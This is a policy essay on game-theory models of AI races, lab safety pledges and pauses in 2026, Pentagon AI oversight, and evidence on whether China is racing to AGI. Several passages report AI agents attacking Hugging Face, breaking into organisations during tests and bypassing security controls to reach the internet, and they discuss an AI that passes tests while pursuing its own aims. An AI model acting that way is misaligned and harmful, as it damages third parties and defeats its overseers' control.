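In this model, a state may pause while its rival races because a pausing state can still win. With equal capabilities, it has an 18% chance of building superintelligence first, and its system would be completely safe. If only one state pauses, the overall chance of catastrophe falls from 15% to about 12%.

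When both states pause, the payoffs still assume that one of them builds superintelligence and does so safely, so the moratorium isn't a real halt. The model is useful for showing when states would want to build superintelligence carefully, but it provides weaker support for a ban.

### Why the conclusions differ

In the moratorium model, a catastrophe can be worse than losing the race, but the 2013 model already allows for this when enmity is below 1. With the payoffs in Roussel and colleagues, enmity equals W/(1 + C), which is the loss from a rival's victory divided by the difference in payoff between victory and catastrophe. If W is 1, a C of 1.6 corresponds to an enmity of 0.38, and a C of 8.9 to about 0.10.

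The bigger disagreement is about what a player can achieve by being careful alone.

| Model | What a player chooses | If it is careful and its rival isn't | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Any safety level | It loses if the rival cuts safety enough to overtake | Close, hostile rivals cut safety |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Any safety level | It may still win through luck | More decisive races are usually more dangerous |
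| Abraham and colleagues | Baseline or accelerated pace | It pays the full cost of the danger anyway | Countries need to trust each other, even if they fear disaster |
| Tan | Whether to deploy first | It faces the same risk of ruin anyway | A worse disaster doesn't deter |
| Roussel and colleagues | Pause or race | It may still win, and would do so safely | Enough fear of disaster makes a pause worthwhile |

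The assumptions may suit different stages of a race. When two states both have nearly ready systems, neither can do much about the other's, and the suicide region describes their problem reasonably well. Years earlier, a careful project still has time to win, and its restraint can affect its rival's behavior. States are therefore likely to gain more from an early agreement.

### Whether safety costs speed

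These five models assume that precautions slow a project down, and Rendall and colleagues also write that AGI is faster and easier to develop without regard for its safety. This is true of some precautions. A laboratory that waits three months for outside tests will release its model three months later, and chips that are running safety experiments can't train a more capable model.

Some precautions also improve the product. Safety researchers helped to develop the method of training models with human feedback, and in 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which had over 100 times as many parameters. Haste can also slow development, since, as Abraham and colleagues point out, a hurried developer might cause minor accidents and the public backlash could stall its work.

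How much a team gains by dropping its precautions also matters. Suppose dropping all of them gained a team only k points, instead of one. The leader's safety in the 2013 model would then be Δ/(ke). With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, safety would rise from 0.2 to 0.4 if k were one half, and to 1, or complete safety, if k were one fifth. Precautions that slowed a team less could therefore make even bitter enemies more careful, without an agreement between them.

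Slowing down and devoting more resources to safety can also have different effects. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies that divide their chips between customers, safety and research on more capable AI. The race begins with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the paper's main example, the race takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe. A common limit on the companies' capability research would lengthen this period to 69 months and reduce the chance to about 4%. If every company instead raised the share of its chips devoted to safety from 5% to 25% but kept racing, the chance would still be 54%.

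These figures are illustrative, and the 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. Time helps so much partly because Gan assumes that half of the usual learning about safety needs no dedicated chips. If nobody learned anything during a delay, a slower race could prolong exposure to dangerous systems. A government that imposed a pause would need to make sure that researchers used it to learn about safety.

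### How much the winner takes

Sharing the prize makes cutting corners less attractive. In the 2013 model with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety rises from 0.2 to 0.3 if the winner gives the runner-up a quarter of the prize, and to 0.6 if the share is 40%. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on the same model to study firms' promises to share exceptional profits. Tan also recommends sharing, but in the example with a ruin of 200, the suicide region would disappear only if the runner-up got about 44% of the prize.

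A state can't share military dominance the way companies divide money, because sharing it means giving it up. Sharing would work better if the main benefits of AGI were medicines and economic growth. Leaders who agreed with James Fearon about nuclear deterrence would also expect a smaller military advantage than Tan assumes.

### Countries that don't act as one

The RAND model assumes that governments guide their companies and can always speed up development by diverting resources from risk mitigation. In 2026, though, the US government didn't decide what any leading laboratory trained next. A race between two countries may therefore be closer to a race among a dozen developers. In the 2013 model with µ = 2, an enmity of 1 and no information, the chance of disaster rises from zero with two teams to 67% with six.

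Governments don't act as single, unified actors either. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a ruling party also has to win elections, so it may make choices that harm the country in the long run. A president who would be blamed for losing the race next year might accept the risk of a disaster that wouldn't happen until after the next election. An agreement between two states would also require each government to make its own companies comply.

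### When an unsafe system is useless in war

These models treat a disaster as equally bad for everyone. That assumption fits an AI that escapes all human control, but not an air-defence system that fails in its first battle, because the failure would be a disaster for the state that relied on it and would help its enemy.

To adapt the 2013 model to such failures, suppose that an unsafe system doesn't work, and that the other state then has time to finish one that does. If the runner-up overtakes with a safety of s − Δ, its chance of ending up ahead is also s − Δ. If it lets the leader go first, it ends up ahead when the leader's system fails, which has a probability of 1 − s. It will therefore overtake only if s − Δ is greater than 1 − s, so the leader can raise its safety to (1 + Δ)/2 without being overtaken.

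If a failed weapon hands victory to the enemy instead of harming both states, a leader with a lead of 0.2 chooses a safety level of 0.6, whatever the enmity. When failure was a shared disaster, the leader chose only 0.2 at an enmity of 1. Two evenly matched states would choose 0.5 instead of 0. Hostility therefore no longer makes states reckless. But states on fairly good terms could become less careful, because a failure would no longer hurt them both. At an enmity of 0.25, the leader's safety level would fall from 0.8 to 0.6.

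Tan applies similar logic to liability. A penalty that falls only on the state that deployed doesn't cancel out, and Tan finds that a penalty equal to the combined harm to both states would eliminate the suicide region.

Armed forces need weapons that work, but this improves safety only when they can find faults in time. A general will reject a drone that keeps crashing, but an AI that plans campaigns well while pursuing its own aims might pass every test until it was too late to correct it. Military buyers are therefore likely to insist on reliability, but this won't necessarily prevent loss of control.

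### States instead of companies

A state could be more or less reckless than a company. A company that comes second loses revenue, and its researchers can join the winner, while a state that comes second may fear for its independence. But a state also has more to lose in a disaster, because a government is responsible for its whole population, whereas Gan's companies count only their own stakes. If its leaders take this responsibility seriously, both W and C are larger for a state, so enmity, which depends on their ratio, need not be higher.

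Companies are easier to stop than countries. In January 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said they would favour a pause if all their competitors paused too. Anthropic's Dario Amodei added that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement" (quoted by Fudenberg and Koh). A government can enforce an agreement among the companies on its own territory, and can also make them pay for harm or share their profits. No authority has these powers over both the United States and China.

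Military secrecy makes restraint harder still. Gan finds that if every laboratory published its capability research at once, they would all slow to the pace they would have chosen together, because none could get ahead. A defence ministry is very unlikely to publish its own, and its secrecy would also make it harder for a rival to confirm that the ministry's project had stopped.

A military route could still reduce the danger if it replaced enough competing developers. In the 2013 model with µ = 2 and private information, five companies with an enmity of 0.5 have a 44% chance of causing a disaster, while two national projects with an enmity of 1 have a 33% chance. But if the companies' enmity were 0.2, their risk would be 10%, and replacing them with the two national projects would more than triple it.

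## Safety under competitive pressure in 2025 and 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic gave up its best-known safety promise, citing its competitors, much as the race models predict. Later in the year both Anthropic and OpenAI held back some of their training, which fits those models less well. Commercial rivalry, the fear of losing customers and investors to another company, explains most of what the companies did. Military rivalry is clearer in the government's refusal to slow the companies down and in the Pentagon's handling of its own AI.

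### The pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, set out the protections its models would need at each level of capability. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put those protections in place before reaching the next level. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, Anthropic now commits to matching or surpassing its competitors' safety efforts, and would delay development only in narrower circumstances. It also publishes safety goals for itself.

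Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *TIME* that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic argued in its announcement that if only careful developers paused, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). A player in a trust dilemma reasons this way when they expect the other side to race.

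Military pressure might also explain the change. Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum about Claude on the day the new policy took effect, and NDTV linked the two events in its headline, *Anthropic Drops Its Core Safety Pledge Amid Deadline Threat From US Government*. But Hegseth's objection wasn't to the pledge to pause, and Anthropic publicly refused his demand two days later. If drafts of the policy from before the dispute already left out the pledge, commercial pressure would be enough to explain the change.

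A more sympathetic explanation is that the pledge was impossible to keep. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* cites a RAND report which found that robustly protecting model weights against state attackers is "currently not possible" and will need help from national security agencies. A company that took the old policy literally might have had to stop even if it had no competitors. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* is more critical, describing a trend of AI companies weakening their commitments as profit incentives grow. It says that Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind lack robust commitments against releasing AI they consider highly dangerous.

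A weaker promise doesn't prove that the models became less safe. To find out, an outside reviewer could compare the protections on Anthropic's later models with those the old policy would have required. If Anthropic skipped protections it could have provided, competition would better explain the weaker promise. If it lacked only protections that no company could provide, the old policy was probably unrealistic.

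### Pauses with and without an incident

Axios reported that OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August 2026, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face. After its models broke into three organisations during badly configured tests, Anthropic halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September because one had bypassed security controls to reach the internet. Later that month Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

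These decisions slowed the companies in a close race, so they are evidence that competition doesn't always override caution. But most of them followed an embarrassing failure, and a company whose agents break into other people's computers can expect investigations and worried customers. Because the company itself bears these consequences, it has a reason to be careful even if it cares only about winning. A pause that didn't follow an incident would be better evidence of caution.

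On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pre-training its next model, the expensive first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, until at least January. He said that neither a security incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted the delay. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers who had worked on making models more capable have moved to safety, security and related teams, and that more than 100 other employees are following them. Smaller-scale research continues, which will make up for some of the lost time.

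The announcement came 11 days after Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public. A longer Chinese version of the article, UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, quotes the Semafor editor Reed Albergotti, who thinks slowing down suits the laboratories because each new model costs more than the last, and investors can more easily see a path to profit if spending slows. Anthropic's shares rose 16% that day, but a broker had also begun recommending them and they had joined an MSCI index, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

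If Anthropic mainly wants to save money, its spending on computing should fall, and training should start whenever the finances look right. If it mainly wants to be careful, the staff and chips should go to safety work, and the delay should continue past January if the safeguards aren't ready, as Amodei has promised.

Even a sincere delay can fit the race models, because in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a longer lead allows the leader to take more precautions. In September, Karpf (2026) wrote in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the commercial race. A delay by a company that was behind would be much stronger evidence against the models.

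### Amodei's proposal

On 12 September, Amodei had called on the whole industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. The first is that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer, because it increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI. The second is that the Hugging Face attack made him fear that a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet within six to 12 months by hijacking huge numbers of computers.

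He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. Today's models can teach them a great deal, so he believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
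2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the problem of checking that everyone complies.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Altman promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Musk wrote "Dario is right", but according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he later added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. If companies did that, the race would continue at the same pace and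 the public would know less about it.

A company can publicly support a slower pace without slowing its own work, so such support is weaker evidence of its intentions than a delay. Critics also suspect regulatory capture, in which leading companies obtain rules that mainly hurt smaller competitors. Amodei says his proposed rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, but he would let regulators decide where the frontier begins. A threshold high enough to exempt start-ups would weaken the critics' case.

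Amodei blames commercial incentives for a "race to the bottom" on safety. He also wants to keep China behind, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he supports restrictions on chip sales and stronger protection against the theft and copying of models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he wrote that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". In his account, commercial competition pushes companies to hurry, and rivalry with China limits how much they can safely slow down.

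Anthropic's new waiting period gives a rough idea of how much commercial competition limits safety measures. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research on making later models more capable. According to UA.News, Amodei would like the law to require an initial wait of 60 to 90 days for everyone. Anthropic's voluntary wait is therefore about a sixth to a quarter as long as the one it would accept if its competitors had to do the same. The shorter period may partly be a cautious start, since he calls it experimental and expects it to grow. If Anthropic lengthened it without a law, that would suggest competition is less of an obstacle.

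Even without competition from China, a joint slowdown might also be illegal, because competitors who agree to delay their products may be breaking antitrust law. UA.News reports that OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal. The government could remove this obstacle without imposing a slowdown itself.

### China as a reason to keep going

The administration rejected Amodei's call. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes Trump as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Trump also argued that China would benefit from American restrictions. On 23 September, hours before Xi Jinping was due in the United States, Cameron Stanley, the head of the Pentagon's AI office, said that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach". MeriTalk reports that he also expected the American technology industry to stay ahead and wanted to use its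 commercial dominance for military purposes.

Amodei wanted to slow down while keeping the American lead, and to seek an agreement with China as well. He hadn't asked the United States to disarm, though Stanley's phrase implies that commercial AI is a weapon the country would be giving up. In May, Emil Michael had put the American lead at six to 12 months, The Cipher Brief reported. If he was right, a delay like Anthropic's six weeks would use up between an eighth and a quarter of it. A delay of a year or two would use up all of it unless China slowed down too, so the official objection is much stronger against a long pause than against a short one.

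Officials may also cite China because it is a convenient argument against regulation they already dislike. Trump wants rapid growth in AI and data centres, and has called opposition to them a "SICK conspiracy". Chip sales are a possible test, because a government worried mainly about China would probably keep advanced chips from it even if American companies lost sales. The administration has allowed Nvidia to sell China some of its older chips. But Michael told the Senate that this could keep China dependent on American technology and discourage it from developing its own, so the sales don't show whether China is the administration's main concern.

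A better test would be a Chinese offer to accept a slowdown that inspectors could verify. If American officials still refused, military rivalry could hardly be their main reason. If they accepted, it would show that Stanley objected to slowing down alone, as he said. Senator Bernie Sanders, who introduced a bill to pause advanced AI development on the day Stanley spoke, has called on Trump and Xi to negotiate such an agreement.

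### The Pentagon's responsible-AI office

The Pentagon has safety principles for AI and a small division to help the department follow them. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on this work in *Artificial Intelligence*. The division had filled only three of its ten posts by February, and 29 of the 64 tasks in a 2022 plan were still incomplete in April, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). In September Stanley said that up to two million people a week were using GenAI.mil, compared with perhaps 80,000 AI users in the whole department before GenAI.mil launched.

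The GAO also questioned officials working on ten AI projects, including systems that identify targets. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) recounts that four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the principles, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously once it was in use. Six had identified risks in using their systems in operations, which is partly a good sign because careful teams look for risks. Ten projects are a small sample of the 378 uses of AI the department had reported, and some of the ten were at an early stage.

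Pressure to compete could explain the empty safety posts, since the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy puts speed first, but ordinary neglect may explain much of the problem. Officials told the GAO that they were unlikely to fill the posts while the AI office was being reorganised. The council that coordinates this work stopped meeting in late 2024, more than a year before the strategy, and resumed in August 2025. Hiring records for the rest of the AI office would help show which mattered more. If teams that build and deploy AI grew while the safety posts stayed empty, the Pentagon was choosing speed, whereas shortages across the office would point to the reorganisation.

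The strategy's wording is harder to blame on a reorganisation. According to the GAO, it "clarified" that responsible AI means using models without usage-policy limits that might restrict lawful military applications. Responsible AI began as a set of ethical principles and now also includes removing restrictions set by the companies. Hegseth's objection to suppliers holding a veto would be more convincing if the Pentagon had replaced the companies' limits with its own equally specific, binding rules. The principles are still guidance in a memorandum, which the GAO's Alissa Czyz told KJZZ falls short of a department instruction.

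### Less information about who is in charge

The AI office redesigned its website when it became the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026. The new leadership page names only Stanley and his deputy, while earlier versions named other officials too. Vincent reports that the Pentagon wouldn't confirm who runs the Maven programme or say how the office is now organised. An anonymous source told her that Maven's director had left the post and that several other senior jobs were vacant.

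Savan Kong, a former Pentagon official, told Vincent that "reorganizing is normal" but that the leadership of a programme like Maven "isn't a minor detail". The department might have removed the names because it hadn't yet filled the jobs. If so, the names should reappear within a few months. If the office fills the jobs and still withholds the names, or refuses to give them to Congress, secrecy becomes the more likely explanation.

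Even then, hiding an organisation chart wouldn't in itself make an AI system less safe, but it would make it harder for soldiers and members of Congress to find the person responsible for a fault.

### Rules for autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09, last updated in 2023, is the Pentagon's policy on weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action. Its requirements include realistic testing and, for some weapons, review by senior officials before the armed forces can use them. In May 2026 Michael told senators that the directive "absolutely needs updating", partly because of what adversaries could do and partly because of lessons from Iran. He mentioned systems that could hunt for mines in the Strait of Hormuz, and an interceptor in space that might have only 90 seconds to hit a Chinese missile before it released decoys.

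This is much clearer evidence of military pressure than anything the AI companies have done, although it concerns weapons rather than AGI. A human may be unable to approve each shot in 90 seconds. The directive could also need revision simply because officials and companies disagree about what counts as an autonomous weapon. Noah Tan (2026) argues for clearer definitions within the existing policy in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

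The text of a revised directive would show which reason mattered more. Clearer definitions with the same tests and reviews would suggest confusion was the problem. Fewer reviews or shorter tests would suggest the Pentagon was giving up some safety for speed, although it might consider a slow defence the greater danger.

The organisation around the directive is already changing. On 30 September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command and complained that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it" (The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*). The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes a new buying process that emphasises rapid testing and fielding, and says the Army wants several kinds of autonomous system in use by fiscal 2028. By 2 December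 the project's leaders had set near-term deadlines for preparing the command (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

Rapid testing can find faults sooner if the results can still delay a weapon, but it becomes dangerous when the fielding date is fixed and the tests have to fit around it. The Senate's defence bill would give a similar new command authority to conduct operational tests. This could bring engineers closer to the weapons' users, but it would also let an organisation under pressure to deliver the weapons judge its own work.

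### If the military ran the project

Moving AGI research into a defence laboratory would probably make theft harder. Anthropic has started to train sensitive models on isolated computers and says it has fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities, which shows that companies can improve their security but also that they had much left to fix. A defence laboratory could add the guards and vetting that Aschenbrenner wants. Pausing would also be safer, because a rival would be less able to steal the model during the pause.

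A clear chain of command is a less certain advantage. In principle, a defence secretary could order a project to stop without worrying about shareholders. But Representative Don Bacon complained at a 2025 hearing that the department often has "too little clarity in who is responsible for what", and the GAO found that the department's responsible-AI council still had no charter defining its duties. Orders from above can also conflict. In May 2026 news reports said that the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, had overruled the Pentagon so that the National Security Agency could keep using Anthropic's models. The Cipher Brief reports that the new contract restricts the use of the models on Americans' data. The higher official imposed a stricter limit than the Pentagon wanted in this case, but another official could just as easily remove such a limit.

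Secrecy would make outside review much harder. METR, an independent group that tests AI models, published an investigation of the Hugging Face attack about six weeks after it happened. If agents from a classified laboratory attacked another organisation, however, the victim might never learn who was responsible, and evaluators with security clearances might be unable to publish what they found. The GAO's review shows Congress can still get an honest account of military AI, but a Senate committee asked for it in 2024 and the results appeared in October 2026, which is far too slow for systems that change every few months. A military AGI project would need cleared evaluators who worked inside it all the time and could report directly to Congress.

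Companies also release products early, but they can usually withdraw a bad model without losing a battle. In a war, a commander might reasonably accept an unreliable mine-hunting drone if the alternative was sending sailors into a minefield. That reasoning would be much harder to defend for an AGI that might escape human control, because the danger would extend far beyond the battlefield. Military buyers have reasons to insist on reliability, but the GAO's findings on monitoring suggest that they don't always do so. Records of how often test results delayed or cancelled Pentagon AI systems would be a better guide to how the department would behave with AGI, especially if they covered systems that commanders urgently wanted.

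## Whether China is racing towards the same goal

American officials usually answer calls for a slowdown by saying that China would not slow down. China clearly wants a leading AI industry and AI for its armed forces, but it is much less clear that its government is trying to build AGI before anyone else, which is how Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define racing.

### The case that China is racing

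The American intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment, published on 18 March 2026, calls AI a "defining technology for the 21st century" and China the "most capable competitor", according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). The Cipher Brief says the agencies believe Beijing has a coordinated national strategy to displace the United States as the global AI leader by 2030. It also describes China as quickly deploying autonomous drones and incorporating swarms of them into its military doctrine.

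Military-civil fusion lets China draw on private companies for this strategy. Xi Jinping made the policy a national strategy in the mid-2010s and has chaired the commission that oversees it since 2017. A law passed that year requires Chinese organisations to support the state's intelligence work. Anthropic could refuse a contract term and take the Pentagon to court, but a Chinese developer would find it very hard to do the same with the PLA. The Cipher Brief reports that the Pentagon added Alibaba and Baidu to its list of Chinese military companies in February.

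Some Chinese developers also say they want to build AGI. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, has said since 2023 that this is his company's aim. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI the company's primary objective in February 2025. In September 2025, he said AGI was only a step towards superintelligence.

People who hold this view can explain why Beijing says so little about AGI. A government that is behind gains nothing by announcing a race, because the announcement would bring tighter chip controls. It can copy the leader's methods cheaply, build up its own chip industry, and push hard for AGI later. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

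### The case that the race is an American story

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI policy at the University of Cambridge, thinks the evidence has been badly misread. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he calls the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". On this view, China is competing in AI much as it competes in electric cars, and Americans have wrongly assumed that it shares their ambition.

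Rendall and colleagues agree that China isn't obviously talking or acting, at least in public, as if it wants to reach superintelligence first. They don't see the secrecy or the controls on technology that surrounded nuclear weapons. They point out that much of the lobbying about a race comes from American technology companies. Some of the people involved probably believe what they say, but others may be exaggerating the threat, as groups with inside knowledge and something to gain have done before.

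The motives of American lobbyists are a good reason to look for evidence of what China is doing from sources other than the companies, but a company that benefits from a claim can still be right.

### Plans and statements

Under its best-known AI plan, from 2017, China aims to become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, the same date given in the threat assessment. But a country could lead in AI innovation without building AGI, and the State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 is mostly about adoption. It sets targets for the adoption of AI agents and smart devices of more than 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, that AI development should be strongly oriented towards applications.

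The one exception is the Politburo's call in April 2023 for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can mean either "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI". The first translation fits the view that China is racing, but the second would cover any large chatbot.

Plans like these are good evidence of what the Chinese government asks of its ministries and provinces, because officials have targets to meet, but they don't rule out a classified programme. They are also a poor guide to whether a state will act on its words. The US government, for example, often talks about winning a race but leaves building AGI to private companies.

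The statements by Liang and Wu have a similar limit. They show that some Chinese companies want AGI, but the government may not share that goal. OpenAI wanted AGI from its founding in 2015, when the American government had little interest in it. Spending is a better test of how hard a company is trying. In February 2025 Alibaba promised at least 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, for AI and cloud computing over three years. That is about $18 billion a year, roughly a tenth of the average planned by Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta for 2026.

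### What the PLA buys

China publishes its total defence budget but no figure for military AI. The best-known estimate comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. In 2021 its researchers studied 343 AI equipment contracts from purchase records the PLA had published in 2020. They scaled up from these and concluded that the PLA was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI.

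The records behind this figure predate ChatGPT and leave out secret purchases, and the total depends on what the researchers counted as AI. The true sum today could easily be several times larger. But even ten times the estimate, $16 billion, would be less than a tenth of what the big American companies each invest in a year on average. If the PLA is paying for an attempt at AGI, it is either hiding an enormous sum or counting on companies to cover most of the cost.

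CSET studied the subject again in 2025, using 2,857 notices of AI-related defence contracts from 2023 and 2024. The winners included many private firms and universities as well as the old state-owned arms makers, so military-civil fusion is happening in practice. Reuters found about a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that mentioned DeepSeek's models. The Cipher Brief cites an analysis by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, that links DeepSeek to the modernisation of the PLA's medical system.

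These records are strong evidence that the PLA wants AI and can get it from civilian suppliers, but much weaker evidence about who directs the research. DeepSeek lets anyone download its models, so a military hospital can use one without the company's help. In 2024 researchers with ties to the PLA described a military tool they had built on Meta's Llama model, which was not taken as evidence that the PLA controlled Meta. A contract that paid a developer to train a new general model, or that set the developer's research goals, would be much stronger evidence of military direction, but it would probably be secret.

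### How far behind China is

Some assessments cited by The Cipher Brief put Chinese models that anyone can download three to six months behind the best American ones, and DeepSeek acknowledged a gap of that size when it released its V4 model in 2026. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into one score and measures how long Chinese models take to match each American record. In January 2026 it found that the delay had averaged seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14. Emil Michael's estimate in May, six to 12 months, gives the United States a slightly larger lead.

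These estimates depend on which models people can see. Carlos Perez of the security firm TrustedSec told The Cipher Brief that China has models it doesn't release. American companies hold models back too, so the real gap could be smaller or larger. Test scores may also overstate the ability of developers who train a model on a rival's answers, because the model can copy the rival's results without its developers learning how to produce the next advance.

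A small gap would show that China could race, but not that it is trying to, since a purely commercial follower could also be seven months behind. The Cipher Brief argues that such a lead hardly matters to an army because armed forces take years to absorb new technology. This is probably right for targeting software or logistics, but it would be wrong if AI began to improve itself so fast that a lead of a few months was decisive.

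Computing power is harder to copy than a model. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about 75% of the performance of the AI supercomputers in its records, and China about 15%. The records covered only 10% to 20% of the world's total and sorted machines by location, so chips that a Chinese company rented in Malaysia would not count towards China's share. Still, a gap this wide makes a near-term Chinese sprint to AGI look difficult, unless it needs far fewer chips than American companies use.

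DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese companies publish their model weights, which a military project would normally keep secret. This is evidence against a secret race, although the companies may publish only the models they don't need to protect. Beijing has also started to treat the people who build these models as valuable to the state. In early 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. If the main Chinese laboratories stopped publishing and their researchers stopped attending conferences, the evidence that China is racing would be much stronger.

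### Chips that Washington offered and Beijing limited

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, and it tightened the rules a year later. But in December 2025 Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China its H200, a powerful chip but not its best, under licences that the Commerce Department grants case by case. A government in a strict race would have kept the tighter rules in place.

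By 11 May 2026 the department had approved 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips for companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million requested, according to a congressional report described in Broadband Breakfast's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). The approved total is more than four times the number of chips in the cluster that trained Grok 4. It included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, even though the Pentagon says that all four companies have ties to the Chinese military.

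Far fewer chips arrived. In July, Commerce Department official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Sales then rose. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of this generation in the quarter to 25 October, according to izvestia.kiev.ua's *Nvidia повністю перекриває експорт потужних процесорів штучного інтелекту до Китаю* ("Nvidia completely cuts off exports of powerful AI processors to China"). At $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 chips.

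Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed a "paucity of orders" from China. But Beijing was limiting imports to reduce China's dependence on American technology. In August, James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that Chinese buyers were each allowed up to about 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside the mainland.

This is some of the best evidence against a Chinese sprint. A government that expected AGI to decide everything within two or three years would surely take every good chip it could get. Beijing instead accepted slower progress now so that its own chip industry would have customers, which makes sense if it expects the contest to last for decades. The evidence is weaker because Chinese companies could still use the chips in data centres abroad. Beijing may also have feared hidden controls in American hardware, since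 its internet regulator questioned Nvidia about them in 2025.

American policy is just as hard to describe as a race. Rendall and colleagues take the H200 decision as a sign that Washington hasn't consistently been racing either. Michael's argument that sales keep China dependent is a possible answer, but it is weak if Beijing refuses to become dependent.

Washington tightened its rules in November after a scandal over Nvidia's links to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rented computing power to Chinese firms. A rule of 16 November restricted such remote access and, according to Business Standard's *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*, required licences for sales to five more countries, including Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, which smugglers had used as a route to China. Nvidia stopped shipping H200s to China that week without explaining why. Bessent still said that no further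 restrictions on the older chips were needed. US policy towards China looks more like the result of an argument between departments than a single strategy, and The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that officials in Beijing see it this way too.

### How belief in a race can start one

Suppose an American official thinks there is a 30% chance that China is secretly racing to AGI. How much a new piece of evidence should change that estimate depends on how much more likely the evidence would be if China were racing than if it weren't. The table shows this calculation with invented numbers, using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability.

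| What the official learns | Likelihood if China is racing | Likelihood if it isn't | New chance that China is racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The PLA is buying AI software | 95% | 90% | 31% |
| China has a huge secret training site | 60% | 10% | 72% |
| A search finds no such site | 40% | 90% | 16% |

The PLA's purchases are weak evidence that China is racing towards the same goal, because any modern army would make them. Finding a secret site would be much stronger evidence. Failing to find one is some evidence that China isn't racing, but only if American spies would have had a good chance of finding it.

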